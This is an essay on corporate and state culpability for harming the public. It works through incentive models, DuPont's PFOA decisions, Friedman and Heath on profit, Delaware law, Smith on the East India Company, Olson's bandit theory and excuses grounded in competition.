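Some defenders of corporations hold that a corporation exists only to deliver value to its shareholders, so calling it immoral is a category mistake. An anonymous questioner on the website AskPhilosophers, answered by the philosopher Pessin (2017), objected that this confuses what corporations tend to do with what they ought to do. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* gives a better argument for the same conclusion. It claims that moral agency requires self-awareness, and that a company is no more self-aware than a chess computer. But even if that is right, the illness still gives the managers who decide whether to treat the water a moral reason to do so.

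### When harming the public pays

The claim about motives can be made precise. Suppose an act gains an agent g and costs society H, and the agent bears a share s of that cost. An agent that considers only its own gains and losses goes ahead when

g > sH

Society as a whole benefits only when g is greater than H. When g is between sH and H, the agent profits from an act that does society more harm than good.

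Suppose the water company saves $10 million by leaving the water untreated, and the resulting illness costs society $100 million. If the company bears 2 per cent of that cost, perhaps because some of its own workers fall sick, it still comes out $8 million ahead, while everyone else loses $98 million.

The threat of a fine adds to the company's expected costs. If the company has a probability p of paying a fine F, and treats a 10 per cent chance of losing 50 as equivalent to a certain loss of 5, it goes ahead when g > sH + pF. With g = 10, sH = 2 and p = 0.1, the two sides are equal at F = 80, so any larger fine deters the company.

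| Fine | Chance of paying it | Company's expected cost | Company's gain | Does it go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2 | 10 | Yes |
| 50 | 10% | 7 | 10 | Yes |
| 80 | 10% | 10 | 10 | Indifferent |
| 100 | 10% | 12 | 10 | No |
| 100 | 5% | 7 | 10 | Yes |

In the last row, the company can halve its chance of being caught by hiding the laboratory results. A fine that would have stopped it no longer does, and hiding the results is worthwhile if it costs less than 3.

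*Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) reconstructs one such choice by the chemical company DuPont, using documents that lawsuits forced the company to release. DuPont used a toxic chemical called PFOA to make Teflon, the non-stick coating, at a plant in West Virginia. By 1984, people inside the company knew that PFOA does not break down and builds up in human blood, and they had just found it in local tap water. Executives met to decide whether to stop using PFOA, cut emissions or carry on as before. They carried on, and the company more than doubled production.

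An incinerator to cut the emissions would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or about $18.8 million in all at 1984 values. Shapira and Zingales estimate the harm at $369 million, counting only six diseases among the 70,000 people living closest to the plant and leaving out damage to the environment. Their comparison assumes the incinerator would have worked, but it would have been worth building even if it had prevented only a tenth of that harm.

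DuPont eventually paid about $1.1 billion in settlements, fines and medical monitoring, nearly all of it more than twenty years after the meeting. Because money paid that much later is worth much less, the total was equivalent to only about $100 million in 1984. An executive who foresaw every payment could still have expected to save money by doing without the incinerator if the chance of being caught was below 19 per cent. That threshold leaves out any loss of reputation. If the executive had expected that loss to cost another $100 million, the threshold would have been about 9 per cent.

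Shapira and Zingales argue that DuPont had a low chance of being caught, because it took four lucky events, including a lawyer who usually defended chemical companies agreeing to sue one. If each had a 50 per cent chance, all four would happen together only about 6 per cent of the time. But this shows only that one route to discovery was unlikely, and there may have been others. Their evidence about enforcement is more convincing. When the US Environmental Protection Agency offered a partial amnesty in 1991, chemical companies sent in 11,000 reports of risks, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined.

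The documents do not show that DuPont's executives consciously decided to hurt anyone. A memo on the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that low-level exposure was not a health hazard, though the memo left out key findings. But the medical and legal departments had favoured stopping, so people in the company could see the moral reason to stop. When the company's scientists asked in 1991 for money to study the effects further, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

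DuPont took much more care over its own staff. In 1981, after learning that PFOA might cause birth defects, it monitored seven pregnant workers, two of whose babies had eye and nostril defects. It moved women out of the PFOA unit but told neither the authorities nor the neighbours. The difference may have had several causes, but one would expect it from a company that gives more weight to a harm when it bears more of the cost.

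The condition g > sH applies to any agent that considers only its own gains and losses, whether a company or a government, although a government may bear a larger share of the harm.

### Friedman's defence of profit

The best-known defence of profit-seeking is *A Friedman doctrine*, an essay by the economist Milton Friedman (1970) in the *New York Times*. Friedman argues that managers work for a company's owners and should do what the owners want, which is generally to make as much money as possible while obeying the law and "ethical custom". If managers spend more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interest justifies, he argues, they are in effect taxing the shareholders, customers or workers and deciding how to spend the proceeds. In his view, those are jobs for elected governments. Managers have no mandate to do them and probably lack the expertise, since running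 a company doesn't teach them how to control inflation, for example.

Friedman allows that the public's interests count, but he proposes a division of labour in which governments weigh those interests and firms obey the resulting rules. This is a moral argument for letting managers set some moral reasons aside, and it works only if governments do weigh the public's interests and make the rules needed to protect them.

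The argument that managers should not spend owners' money on social causes is most persuasive for causes such as hiring the long-term unemployed or holding down prices to fight inflation. People disagree about which causes deserve money, and nobody elected the manager to choose. But managers need no mandate to avoid doing harm, such as poisoning the neighbours, and owners cannot authorise them to do what the owners have no right to do themselves.

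Friedman's principles also count against pollution. He likes markets because they rest on unanimous consent, meaning that everyone who takes part either benefits or can decline. People whose tap water contains PFOA never agreed to its being there. If it is wrong for a manager to impose a cost on shareholders without a vote, it is hard to see why contaminating the neighbours' water without their consent is any better.

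Friedman's defence is harder to sustain when a firm hides evidence. He requires firms to compete without deception or fraud, which seems to rule this out. But the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 presumed that chemicals already in use were safe, and companies had to report only evidence of a "substantial" risk. As Shapira and Zingales explain, a company could tell regulators, and itself, that its evidence showed some risk but not a substantial one. Friedman could condemn a company that kept quiet for that reason only by appealing to ethical custom. He would then be accepting that managers can have a duty that no legislature has imposed and that costs shareholders money.

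Lobbying is an even harder problem for Friedman. DuPont and other large chemical companies lobbied over the 1976 Act and helped to shape it. Nothing in Friedman's essay forbids this, and one passage suggests that he could not object to it. He complains that companies present self-interest as social responsibility, which he thinks harms the foundations of a free society. Yet he says it would be inconsistent to ask executives to stop, because that would be asking them to exercise social responsibility. By the same reasoning, he could not ask them not to lobby for weak pollution rules. But a firm that has helped to weaken the rules can hardly excuse itself by saying that protecting the public was the government's job.

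### Heath's stricter rules

The philosopher Joseph Heath also defends profit-seeking, but on conditions that rule out much of what DuPont did. In his view, firms may compete for profit because competition tends to produce efficient outcomes, in which nobody can be better off without someone else being worse off. Markets fail to do this when firms can push costs onto outsiders or know things that their customers don't. Heath concludes that firms must not profit from such failures. A review of his book *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists the rules he draws from this, including that firms should minimise their external costs and should not oppose regulation that corrects market imperfections.

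Heath can therefore condemn hiding evidence and lobbying for weaker rules, whether or not the law forbids them. A firm that hides its test results exploits what outsiders don't know, and one that lobbies against a sound pollution rule is trying to keep a market failure it profits from.

*Moving Beyond Market Failure* objects to part of this, arguing that when companies seek special advantages from the state and the public suffers, the failure is the government's and not the market's. This is a difficulty for Heath, who derives his rules from the way markets ought to work, and the article offers an amendment to his approach. The objection matters less for culpability, because a company that asks for a harmful rule and a legislature that grants it can both do wrong, whether we call the failure the market's or the government's.

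More fundamentally, efficiency is an odd basis for a duty not to harm people. Endörfer and Larue, in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, argue that Heath's approach does not rule out some significant harms. Suppose treating a town's water would cost 100, but the residents are so poor that they could pay at most 60 to avoid the illness. No deal between them and the company could then leave both better off, so leaving the water contaminated counts as efficient. The residents still have a serious complaint, and their poverty does not make it less serious.

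Endörfer and Larue also argue that Heath's duties can't apply to managers alone, because markets would still be inefficient if everyone else exploited market failures. Many people do exploit them, and a firm that holds back may lose business to one that doesn't. Even if such competition excuses a firm, the firm may still have a moral reason to hold back.

### Do firms aim only at profit?

Both Friedman and his critics assume that a company normally aims at profit, but the philosopher Onora O'Neill describes the aims of corporations as "typically diverse and multiple" (quoted in Williams 2018, *Ranking Agents of Justice*). Her article *Agents of Justice* (2001) examines what bodies other than states can do for justice where states are weak. She adds that corporations can use their influence to support greater justice, greater injustice or the status quo.

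openDemocracy's *In Swell Oil we trust* imagines an oil company's chairman making a similar point in a speech. He says that his company needs profit in the way that people need to breathe, but people don't live in order to breathe. The company also wants to make good products, employ people well and benefit the countries where it drills.

Real chairmen say such things too, and it is hard to know how much to believe. A firm can easily hold several aims while the same act serves them all, so the test is what it does when one of them costs money. DuPont's chief executives had a reputation as environmental visionaries, yet the company still went without a $1 million incinerator. O'Neill's claim is enough to show that C1 is not true of firms by definition. But we can learn how many firms regularly give up profit for the public's sake only from their behaviour, not from a description of their aims.

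Her point about what firms can do is more damaging to them. If a company can pursue other aims, it can't claim that its nature forced it to ignore the public. Williams adds that having profit as its main purpose doesn't limit a firm to one set of duties. A taxi driver, for example, also works for money but still has to stop for pedestrians. Williams also argues that any agent has a duty not to cause harm, and that an agent that has contributed to an injustice acquires a duty to remedy it.

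### What the law asks of directors

The campaign group Corporate Watch (2017) overstates the law, at least in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, when it claims that companies "are legally bound to maximise profits". Such a duty would give directors a legal reason to put profit before the public, and the group infers from it that any talk of social responsibility must be insincere.

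Delaware does direct boards towards the interests of the company and its stockholders. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a stockholder in Meta, the owner of Facebook, argued that its directors should consider the interests of typical investors, who own shares in many companies and therefore lose when Meta imposes costs on the rest of the economy. In terms of the earlier condition, these investors bear a larger share s of Meta's external costs than Meta does. The court dismissed the case, holding that directors owe "firm-specific" duties and that the plaintiff had made no persuasive case for changing this (opinion on the Delaware Courts website).

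That ruling means that stockholders can't force a board to reduce external costs for the sake of their other investments, but it doesn't forbid the board to reduce them. Kramer Levin's *Court Dismisses Stockholder Suit Against Meta* reads the decision as allowing, but not requiring, a company to adopt the wider model. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) takes a similar view, though it regrets that the court's broad wording casts some doubt on the board's freedom.

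In practice, directors have considerable freedom, because Delaware courts normally defer to them when they make an informed business decision in good faith and without a conflict of interest. If a board pays to treat its water and says that it wants to avoid lawsuits and keep its customers, a court is very unlikely to overrule it. The main exception is the sale of control of a company, when the 1986 case *Revlon* requires directors to seek the best price reasonably available for stockholders.

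Since 2013, Delaware has also allowed companies to organize as public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. On paper, these directors have a legal reason to weigh the public. The form is still uncommon on the stock market. According to Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, nearly two dozen of these companies are publicly traded or plan to be soon.

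Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco report in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that a court first ruled on the duties of these companies' directors on 29 July 2026. The case, *Drakes Landing*, concerned MPower Financing, a student lender short of cash. A committee of its board accepted about $28 million in loans from two existing investors, on terms that could raise their stake from about a quarter of the company to nearly 85 per cent. Other stockholders sued, saying the committee should have searched harder for a better deal. The court dismissed the claims, holding that directors of a public benefit corporation have no duty to get the highest price because such a duty would contradict their duty to balance stockholders' financial interests with other interests.

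The decision frees these directors from having to put price first, but does much less to make them consider the public. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) explains that the law treats directors as having done their duty if their decision was informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The court took this last phrase to cover only something like outright waste. The plaintiffs complained only about price, and they lost partly because they did not show that the committee failed to inform itself about all three interests. People affected by a company's conduct are in a weaker position still, because the statute gives them no right to sue over how directors balance those interests.

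So Delaware law nearly always allows directors to treat the water, whichever form the company takes, and those who choose to save the money instead can't blame company law for that choice.

### Does moral conduct pay?

Some advocates of corporate responsibility hope none of this matters much, because firms that treat the public well make more money in the long run. If bad conduct always led to lawsuits, lost customers and trouble hiring, a firm would bear most of the harm it did. Then s in the condition would be close to 1, and even an indifferent firm would behave well.

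Seeking profit sometimes gives a firm reason to weigh the public, and experiments by Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people tend to overlook this. Economists are less pessimistic about profit than the public is. Shapira and Zingales cite a 2022 survey in which 47 per cent of leading financial economists said that maximising profit does not create significant external costs, while 30 per cent said that it does.

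Shapira and Zingales conclude that reputation protects the public when harms are immediate, concentrated and certain, but fails when they are delayed, dispersed and probabilistic. A water company that gives a whole town stomach cramps will be in the news within days, while one that slightly raises the rate of kidney cancer over thirty years may never be found out. By the time newspapers covered PFOA, the people who had made DuPont's decisions in the 1980s had died or retired, or were not mentioned in the coverage.

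*Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* repeats the philosopher John Corvino's objection that the appeal to profit fails in exactly the cases where business ethics is most needed. When doing right is also profitable, a firm hardly needs ethics to tell it what to do. openDemocracy's fictional chairman agrees that bad conduct is sometimes profitable, but suggests that companies that genuinely care about the public may do better than those that only pretend to, because people can tell the difference and distrust the pretenders. A company can't gain this advantage by deciding to care about the public in order to profit, because people distrust that motive.

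Evidence about whole companies is mixed. The same article cites the management scholar Henry Mintzberg for evidence that the most profitable corporations put the least emphasis on social responsibility. Yet in the first study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, experts rated the conduct of more profitable firms higher. The difference between emphasis and conduct may explain part of the conflict. Neither pattern shows that good conduct raises or lowers profit, because a rich company can more easily afford to behave well, and one in trouble may advertise its virtues to win back customers.

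## Do governments have more reason than firms to weigh the public?

A firm that makes a town ill may lose almost nothing, but a government that taxes the town loses revenue when people can't work. Governments therefore seem to have a selfish reason, which firms lack, to protect the public. In Book IV of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), the economist Adam Smith made an early version of this argument about an organisation that was both a firm and a government.

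### A company that ruled Bengal

The East India Company began in 1600 as a group of London merchants with a royal monopoly on English trade with the East Indies. By Smith's time it also governed Bengal. In *The British East India Company*, Murphy (2022) notes that it could sign treaties, raise armies, run courts and collect taxes, which no modern corporation can do. In *Mr. Burke's Speech, on the 1st December 1783*, the politician Edmund Burke told Parliament that the Company drew seven million pounds a year from its territories, commanded sixty thousand soldiers and ruled thirty million people.

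Smith reasoned that a ruler's revenue comes out of the people's income, so a ruler gains when they produce more. This was especially true in Bengal, where most of the revenue was rent on land, which rises with the quantity and value of the crops. As a ruler, the Company should have wanted as many buyers as possible to compete for Bengal's goods.

As a merchant, the Company wanted the opposite. It bought goods in India to sell in Europe, so it gained from keeping rival buyers out and prices in Bengal low. It could also gain from holding down production. Smith had heard that the Dutch company burned spices in good years to keep up the price in Europe. In Bengal, he was told, a Company official with opium to sell would order a peasant to plough up a field of poppies and sow rice, on the pretence of preventing a famine. Officials had rice fields ploughed up for poppies when opium promised an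 unusual profit.

Smith thought that the Company would have earned more in the long run by ruling well, and that its directors in London misjudged their own interest. Trade was their main business, and they treated government as a way to buy more cheaply. Out of habit, they preferred "the little and transitory profit of the monopolist" to a ruler's larger and more lasting revenue, a mistake that better information might have corrected.

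It would not have corrected the Company's employees in India, who traded on their own account and hoped to go home rich. Smith wrote that once an employee had left with his fortune, he would not care if an earthquake swallowed the country. The employees also dealt in far more goods than the Company did, including food, so their private monopolies could do more damage. LitCharts' *Joint-Stock Company Quotes in The Wealth of Nations* reproduces a passage in which Smith says that shareholders, too, seldom cared whether the empire prospered, and bought stock for a vote in appointing "the plunderers of India".

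Donoghue (2024), in *Adam Smith on the "Wretched Spirit of Monopoly"*, argues that Smith was attacking both the monopoly and the combination of economic and political power. That makes the Company an awkward example for both sides of this dispute, because critics of corporations can say that the profit motive ruined a government, while critics of government can reply that a merchant without soldiers could never have ordered anyone to plough up a field.

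### The bandit who settles down

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, by the economist Mancur Olson (1993), turned the point about rulers into a general theory. Olson started from the case of Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed people heavily but suppressed roving bandits. Most people in Feng's territory much preferred him to the bandits, and Olson asked why they would favor a thief who stayed over thieves who robbed them and moved on.

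Olson argues that a roving bandit has no reason to leave his victims anything, while a "stationary bandit" who controls a territory can come back every year for a share. The stationary bandit gains if his victims produce more, so he takes only part of what they earn and protects them from other thieves. Olson calls this an encompassing interest, a stake in a society's total income so large that harming the society also hurts its holder.

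McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, made the theory mathematical, and Azfar and McGuire (2001), in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, restate the equations. Suppose the ruler takes a fixed share t of all income and spends G on public goods such as roads, courts and flood defences. Total income is Y(G), which rises with G. The ruler keeps tY(G) − G, so he goes on spending until one more dollar brings in exactly one more dollar of tax:

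tY′(G) = 1, or Y′(G) = 1/t

Here Y′(G) is the income that the last dollar of spending adds to the whole society. Society gains from more spending as long as each extra dollar adds more than a dollar of income. Ignoring any damage done by the taxes themselves, the best level of spending for society is therefore where Y′(G) = 1. A ruler who takes a third of all income stops spending when the last dollar still adds three dollars. The invented projects below cost $10 million each.

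| Project | Income it adds ($ million) | Ruler's third ($ million) | Good for society? | Does the ruler build it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 60 | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Flood wall | 36 | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| Schools | 24 | 8 | Yes | No |
| Monument | 6 | 2 | No | No |

The ruler also taxes too much. He raises the rate until any further increase would shrink the economy so much that he collected less. A ruling majority stops sooner because its members earn their own incomes in addition to sharing the taxes. In one of Olson's examples, a majority earns three-fifths of national income and takes another fifth from everyone else. Because it receives four-fifths of national income, it stops taking more when the last dollar it takes reduces that income by $1.25. An autocrat who collects half of national income would stop only when the reduction reached $2. McGuire and Olson prove that a majority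 that earns a large enough share of national income takes nothing from everyone else.

Small groups have much weaker reasons for restraint. Olson estimates that a typical American lobby represents less than 1 per cent of the country's income-earning capacity, so it has no selfish reason to stop seeking favours until they cost society at least a hundred times what the lobby gains. If a government simply does what such a lobby wants, the government's large stake in the economy does not protect the public.

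McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, later qualified the result on public goods by showing that a selfish ruler does not always invest too little. Heavy taxation can shrink the economy so much that he spends more on public works than a gentler government would, to win back some of the lost income. His subjects still lose from the taxes he keeps for himself.

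### The water utility in a state's hands

The same reasoning applies to harm. The water company met the earlier condition for going ahead, g > sH, because it saved $10 million and bore only $2 million of a $100 million harm.

Suppose instead that a national government owns the utility and collects 30 per cent of its citizens' income. If the illness costs citizens $100 million in income, the treasury loses $30 million, so a government that cares only about money treats the water. But if the contaminated water flows across a border and 95 per cent of that $100 million loss falls on foreigners, citizens lose only $5 million and the treasury loses $1.5 million, so the same government leaves the water untreated.

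| Who decides | Harm the agent counts as its own ($ million) | Saving ($ million) | Does it go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company bearing 2% of the harm | 2 | 10 | Yes |
| State taxing 30%, all the harm at home | 30 | 10 | No |
| State taxing 30%, 95% of the harm abroad | 1.5 | 10 | Yes |
| State counting citizens' losses in full, 95% of the harm abroad | 5 | 10 | Yes |

The government in the last row represents its citizens perfectly, counting every dollar they lose as its own, yet it still poisons the foreigners. It is more cautious than the revenue-minded state, going ahead only when more than nine-tenths of the harm falls abroad, rather than more than two-thirds. But even perfect accountability to citizens gives a government no selfish reason to count harm to foreigners.

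Even at home, the result depends on the harm being lost income. Illness also causes pain and grief, and it kills retired people, who pay little tax. If only a third of the $100 million were lost income, and the state paid for no medical care, the treasury would lose $10 million and have no financial reason to prefer either choice.

The same arithmetic suggests that a state has better incentives when it regulates a private polluter than when it runs the polluting utility. Suppose leaving the water untreated saves $10 million and costs citizens $20 million. A state that owns the utility keeps the whole saving and loses $6 million in tax revenue, so it goes ahead. If a private company owns the utility and pays 30 per cent tax on the saving, the state gains only $3 million by allowing the pollution and still loses $6 million, so it should forbid it.

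### Minorities, people without votes and future people

A ruler who lives off taxes cares about people's losses only to the extent that they reduce his tax revenue. He values members of a minority who earn average incomes as much as anyone else, but places very little value on subsistence farmers who sell nothing, whatever group they belong to.

Majority rule can be more dangerous for a minority than McGuire and Olson's result suggests. In Azfar and McGuire's version of the model, everyone pays the same tax rate and public goods raise the income of the whole society, so a majority can't easily damage the minority's income without damaging its own. But many real harms are local. If a reservoir serves only the minority's district, the majority can leave it contaminated and lose only some tax revenue.

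*The Political Economy of Liberal Democracy* approaches the problem through political bargaining. It distinguishes three kinds of rights: property rights, which elites care about most; political rights, which majorities care about most; and civil rights, which give minorities equality before the law. When an elite and a majority settle on democracy between themselves, they generally leave civil rights unprotected.

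Giving the minority a government of its own may not help either. Azfar and McGuire model a central ruler who extracts all he can from a region but lets it elect a local government that can tax and spend. The local government does nothing, even though it cares only about its residents. The ruler's taxes are already higher than the residents would choose, so any extra local tax would cost them more than the public goods it paid for were worth.

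People without votes do not always fare worse. Smith pointed out that Jersey and Guernsey had no way to resist Parliament, yet paid lighter taxes than any part of Great Britain. This is one case, and the islands may have been too small to be worth taxing heavily, but it is a reason not to assume that a government exploits everyone it can.

A ruler's reason to protect future people depends on how far ahead he looks. Olson argues that a dictator who expects to last only a year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield in that year, much as a roving bandit would. For the same reason, he loses nothing from an illness that appears thirty years after the contamination. A king who expects a long reign has more reason to care about such delayed harm, so Olson thinks his subjects have good reason to mean it when they say "long live the king". If the king also hopes to leave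 the country to his children, he looks even further ahead.

Olson concedes that elected leaders may think even less about the long term than dictators do. His argument relies on independent courts to protect property and contracts beyond any politician's term. That protection reassures investors, but it doesn't help people not yet born, who have no property or contracts.

### Do officials share the state's interest?

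This reasoning treats the state as a single decision-maker that bears every loss of revenue. Public choice theorists, who apply economists' methods to politics, reject that assumption. James Buchanan, who describes public choice as a research programme in *Politics Without Romance* (2003), told the interviewer Aaron Steelman in 2004 that its practitioners are sceptical that people in politics necessarily promote the public interest. He took a stricter position in a 1986 paper, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2018), arguing that economists should presume that officials pursue their own ends and should use the same model of behaviour for public and private roles. In his view, if officials and managers act differently, economists should explain this by the different constraints on them.

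In the water example, the treasury bears the $30 million loss. The manager who decides whether to treat the water might win a promotion for staying within budget, and might not live in the town. That manager's personal share of the harm is close to zero, even though the state's share is 30 per cent. Smith noticed the same gap between the East India Company and its employees.

Public choice theory undermines the claim that governments protect people out of self-interest, but it does not show that they are worse than firms. Company managers don't own most of the profit they make either, and they can ruin an organisation for a bonus. If we assume that officials and managers have the same motives, we have to compare the rules they work under. According to an Econlib essay, Buchanan's project was also a theory of how rules arise and restrain predation.

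In Econlib's *The Threat of Leviathan*, a chapter from one of his books, Buchanan also suggests that reform would be easier if people stopped searching for "evil men" and looked at "institutions manned by ordinary people". Smith had written that he meant to censure the Company's system of government, not the character of its employees, and that their loudest critics would probably have behaved no better. This is good advice for designing institutions, but it is weaker as a defence of the official who had the peasant's field ploughed up, because an order can be wrong even if most people would have given it.

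### The people a leader needs

A leader who wants to stay in office can't consider only revenue. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues use the term "winning coalition" for the people whose support a leader needs to stay in power. They predict that leaders with small coalitions will rely on private rewards, while leaders with large ones will provide more public goods.

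Suppose a leader has $100 million to spend, and could use it to provide clean water worth $50 to each inhabitant. A dictator who depends on 1,000 army officers can give each of them $100,000 instead, which they will prefer. A president who needs five million voters could give them only $20 each, which is worth less to them than the water. So even a president as selfish as the dictator has reason to provide the water.

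Private rewards are also useful to a leader because he or she can withhold them from opponents. It is easier to deny an opponent a government job than to deny clean water to one house on a street. In a model by Persico (2022), if the incumbent survives, citizens who backed the incumbent receive everything the incumbent promised, while those who backed the opponent receive only part of it. The larger the difference, the more reason citizens have to support the incumbent.

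Smith described something similar in Britain, where he thought the Crown had made Parliament manageable by giving offices to its members. He also thought no nation willingly gives up even an unprofitable province, because its governing class would lose "many places of trust and profit". He thought Britain as a whole lost money by ruling its colonies, but its merchants gained from the monopoly on colonial trade and its politicians gained jobs to hand out.

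On this theory, democracies should usually treat their citizens better than dictatorships do, and elections can give leaders a reason to prevent even harms that cost the treasury little, such as famine among the very poor. But this protects only people whose support leaders might need, which excludes foreigners and citizens whose votes the government has already given up on.

The theory can also apply to companies. A chief executive needs the support of a very small coalition, made up of a board and perhaps a few large shareholders. That fits Chomsky's guess that Aetna would replace a head who lobbied against the company's interests. The theory gives critics of corporations a better argument than the profit motive does, because companies and elected governments would still differ even if every executive and every politician were equally selfish.

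### Do public servants care more?

One reply to public choice is that some officials do want to serve the public. The management scholars James Perry and Lois Wise named this "public service motivation" in 1990, and researchers have since tested whether government employees have more of it.

Studies of whether government jobs attract dishonest people have found different results in different countries. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017), Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang paid Indian students according to the dice rolls they reported, with nobody checking. Students whose reports were suspiciously high were more likely to want a government job. In *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2019), Sebastian Barfort and colleagues found that more honest students in Denmark were more likely to want to work in public service. A plausible explanation is that dishonest people seek government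 jobs where those jobs offer opportunities for corruption.

Public employees may also become less public-spirited over time. Margaretha Buurman and colleagues (2012), in *Public Sector Employees*, offered Dutch workers a reward they could take as a gift certificate or a lottery ticket, or give to charity. Early in their careers, public employees were more likely than private ones to choose charity, but this difference disappeared and then reversed with longer service. Some public employees seemed to feel that they already gave enough through badly paid work.

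Still, when an official has little to gain personally from harming the public, a little concern for others can be enough to deter them. Suppose that keeping quiet about the contaminated water is worth $20,000 to a salaried manager. If the manager gives strangers' losses a thousandth of the weight they give their own, a harm of $100 million counts as $100,000 and outweighs the gain. An owner who keeps the whole $10 million saving and bears $2 million of the harm would need to give other people's losses about 8 per cent of the weight they give their own for the harm to outweigh the gain.

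That counts in favour of public bodies where officials earn fixed salaries and can't take bribes, but it counts equally in favour of a company whose managers earn fixed salaries. It would not have restrained the East India Company's employees, who expected to make fortunes. Devotion to the public can also exclude foreigners. An official who cares deeply about fellow citizens may be all the more willing to save them $10 million at foreigners' expense.

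### Interest and duty

A government may owe people protection whether or not it gains from protecting them. Burke held that anyone with political power over others must ultimately use it for their benefit, and he called such power a trust. He applied the same principle to commercial privileges like the East India Company's monopoly. He admitted that Parliament had sold the Company its authority in India, but said, "We had not a right to make a market of our duties."

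Burke was speaking about people who had no votes in Britain. Parliament had little reason to consider them if only taxes and coalitions mattered, yet he thought it would be an accomplice if it let the abuse continue under its authority. His argument makes sense only if a government can have a duty to people even when serving them is not in its interest.

Culpability depends on what an actor owes people, because an act can be wrong whether or not it is profitable. The state that contaminates a foreign town's water wrongs the people there, even though its treasury loses only $1.5 million. A state that treats its own citizens' water only to protect its tax revenue does what it should but deserves no moral credit for caring about them.

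Interests are still useful for predicting who will do harm, which a council needs to know before it sells its waterworks, and they can help explain harm afterwards. Smith thought the Company's directors hurt Bengal partly because they misunderstood what was good for their own revenue, while many of their employees fully understood what they were doing and profited from it. An inquiry would have reason to blame those employees more, but because of what they knew and chose to do, not because they had a smaller stake in Bengal.

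## Do competition and political necessity excuse harm?

Even someone who knowingly harms the public may have a defence. Companies often say that their competitors left them no choice, and governments say the same about voters, budgets or foreign enemies.

A defence of this kind can be a justification, which shows that the act was not wrong, or only an excuse, which leaves it wrong. Suppose a worker at a dam opens a gate and floods a farm. If the dam was about to burst above a town, the worker has a justification. If the dam was safe but a faulty gauge showed otherwise, and the worker had no reason to distrust the gauge, flooding the farm was wrong but the worker has an excuse.

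Silver and Garofalo, in *Excusing Corporate Wrongdoing and The State of Nature*, adopt a popular account of excuses. We can normally infer from a wrongful act that the agent meant to harm the victim or cared too little about them, and an excuse blocks that inference. If Jill puts poison in Mary's tea, we suspect malice until we learn that Jill took it from a bag labelled "sugar" and that the label was not her fault.

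### Organisations built not to care

On this account, blame responds to the attitude an act reveals, which philosophers call the agent's quality of will. The idea owes much to P. F. Strawson, who treated resentment as a reaction to the ill will or indifference that others show us. This idea of blame is hard to apply to an organisation built to ignore the public. For example, the water company's founders might have written its rules so that its decisions depend only on costs and revenue, not on illness.

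One could argue that this makes the company less culpable. Nobody resents a flood, because a flood has no attitude towards the people it drowns. If the company is unable to give the public any weight, then its failure to do so reveals no more ill will than the flood does. The argument is even simpler if ill will has to be felt, since many philosophers deny that companies feel anything. (Rich (2016), in *The Moral Agency of Corporations and its Implications for Criminal Law Theory*, disagrees, arguing that corporations have emotional states drawn from those of their members.)

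The opposite argument is that we blame people for indifference. An agent can disregard people without feeling anything, by giving their interests too little weight, and this company gives those interests no weight. A landlord who has trained himself never to think about his tenants' safety is no less guilty than one who thinks about it and feels torn.

Which argument is right depends on why the company "cannot" care. An organisation that has no way to take in evidence of harm, or to act on it, is not fit to be held responsible. But most companies that ignore the public can do both. DuPont's monitoring of its pregnant workers shows that it could respond to evidence about health when it wanted to, so its silence towards the neighbours was a choice that showed disregard.

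A defender of the company might add that it didn't choose its founding rules. Silver and Garofalo mention the philosopher Gary Watson, who described our mixed feelings about blaming people with terrible upbringings. A newly founded company may deserve some of the same sympathy. But unlike a person's childhood, a company's rules can often be changed at the next board meeting, so this defence becomes weaker the longer the company knowingly keeps them.

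The people who design such an organisation can be culpable too. A founder who sends all laboratory reports to the lawyers, so that directors can truthfully say they never saw them, is culpable for the resulting illness even if it occurs after the founder retires. A founder who did the same to save paperwork may only have been careless. Directors who later learn that people are falling ill and keep the arrangement have less excuse than the careless founder, because they know what it does. Rich holds that employees who discover a wrong also have a responsibility, as members of the corporation, to make it known, but leaves open whether they are personally to blame if they don't.

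Rich denies that the corporate form itself makes companies immoral, and thinks many criticisms of corporations are criticisms of the business ethos of capitalist societies. That ethos may explain why so many founders and directors make similar choices, but it doesn't excuse them. Governments can also build indifferent organisations. If a legislature forbids its water agency to consider illness across the border, the legislators are culpable for the foreseeable results.

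### Hobbes and the market

A company that cares about the public may still say its rivals forced it to do harm. Silver and Garofalo assess this excuse using Hobbes's idea of the state of nature. Two people are in a state of nature relative to each other when neither has authority over the other and no third party has authority over both. An effective authority makes rules, enforces them and keeps people generally secure. Without one, people have to rely on their own strength.

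Hobbes thought that moral rules still bind people's consciences in this condition, so they must want to follow them. But they don't always have to act on them, because anyone who behaved well while nobody else did would become "prey to others". Silver and Garofalo conclude that an agent has an excuse when two conditions hold:

- it has no assurance that others will obey the norms that protect it;
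- it has to break a norm to avoid a serious setback to its vital interests, meaning what it needs to survive and flourish.

If both are true, the act doesn't show ill will, since the agent may have wanted to do the right thing and been ashamed of failing. This differs from duress, in which the agent responds to an immediate threat, such as a gun to the head. A competitive market creates a general insecurity instead. (Rich thinks duress itself can excuse a corporation only in very limited circumstances, and only if the corporation acts from fear.)

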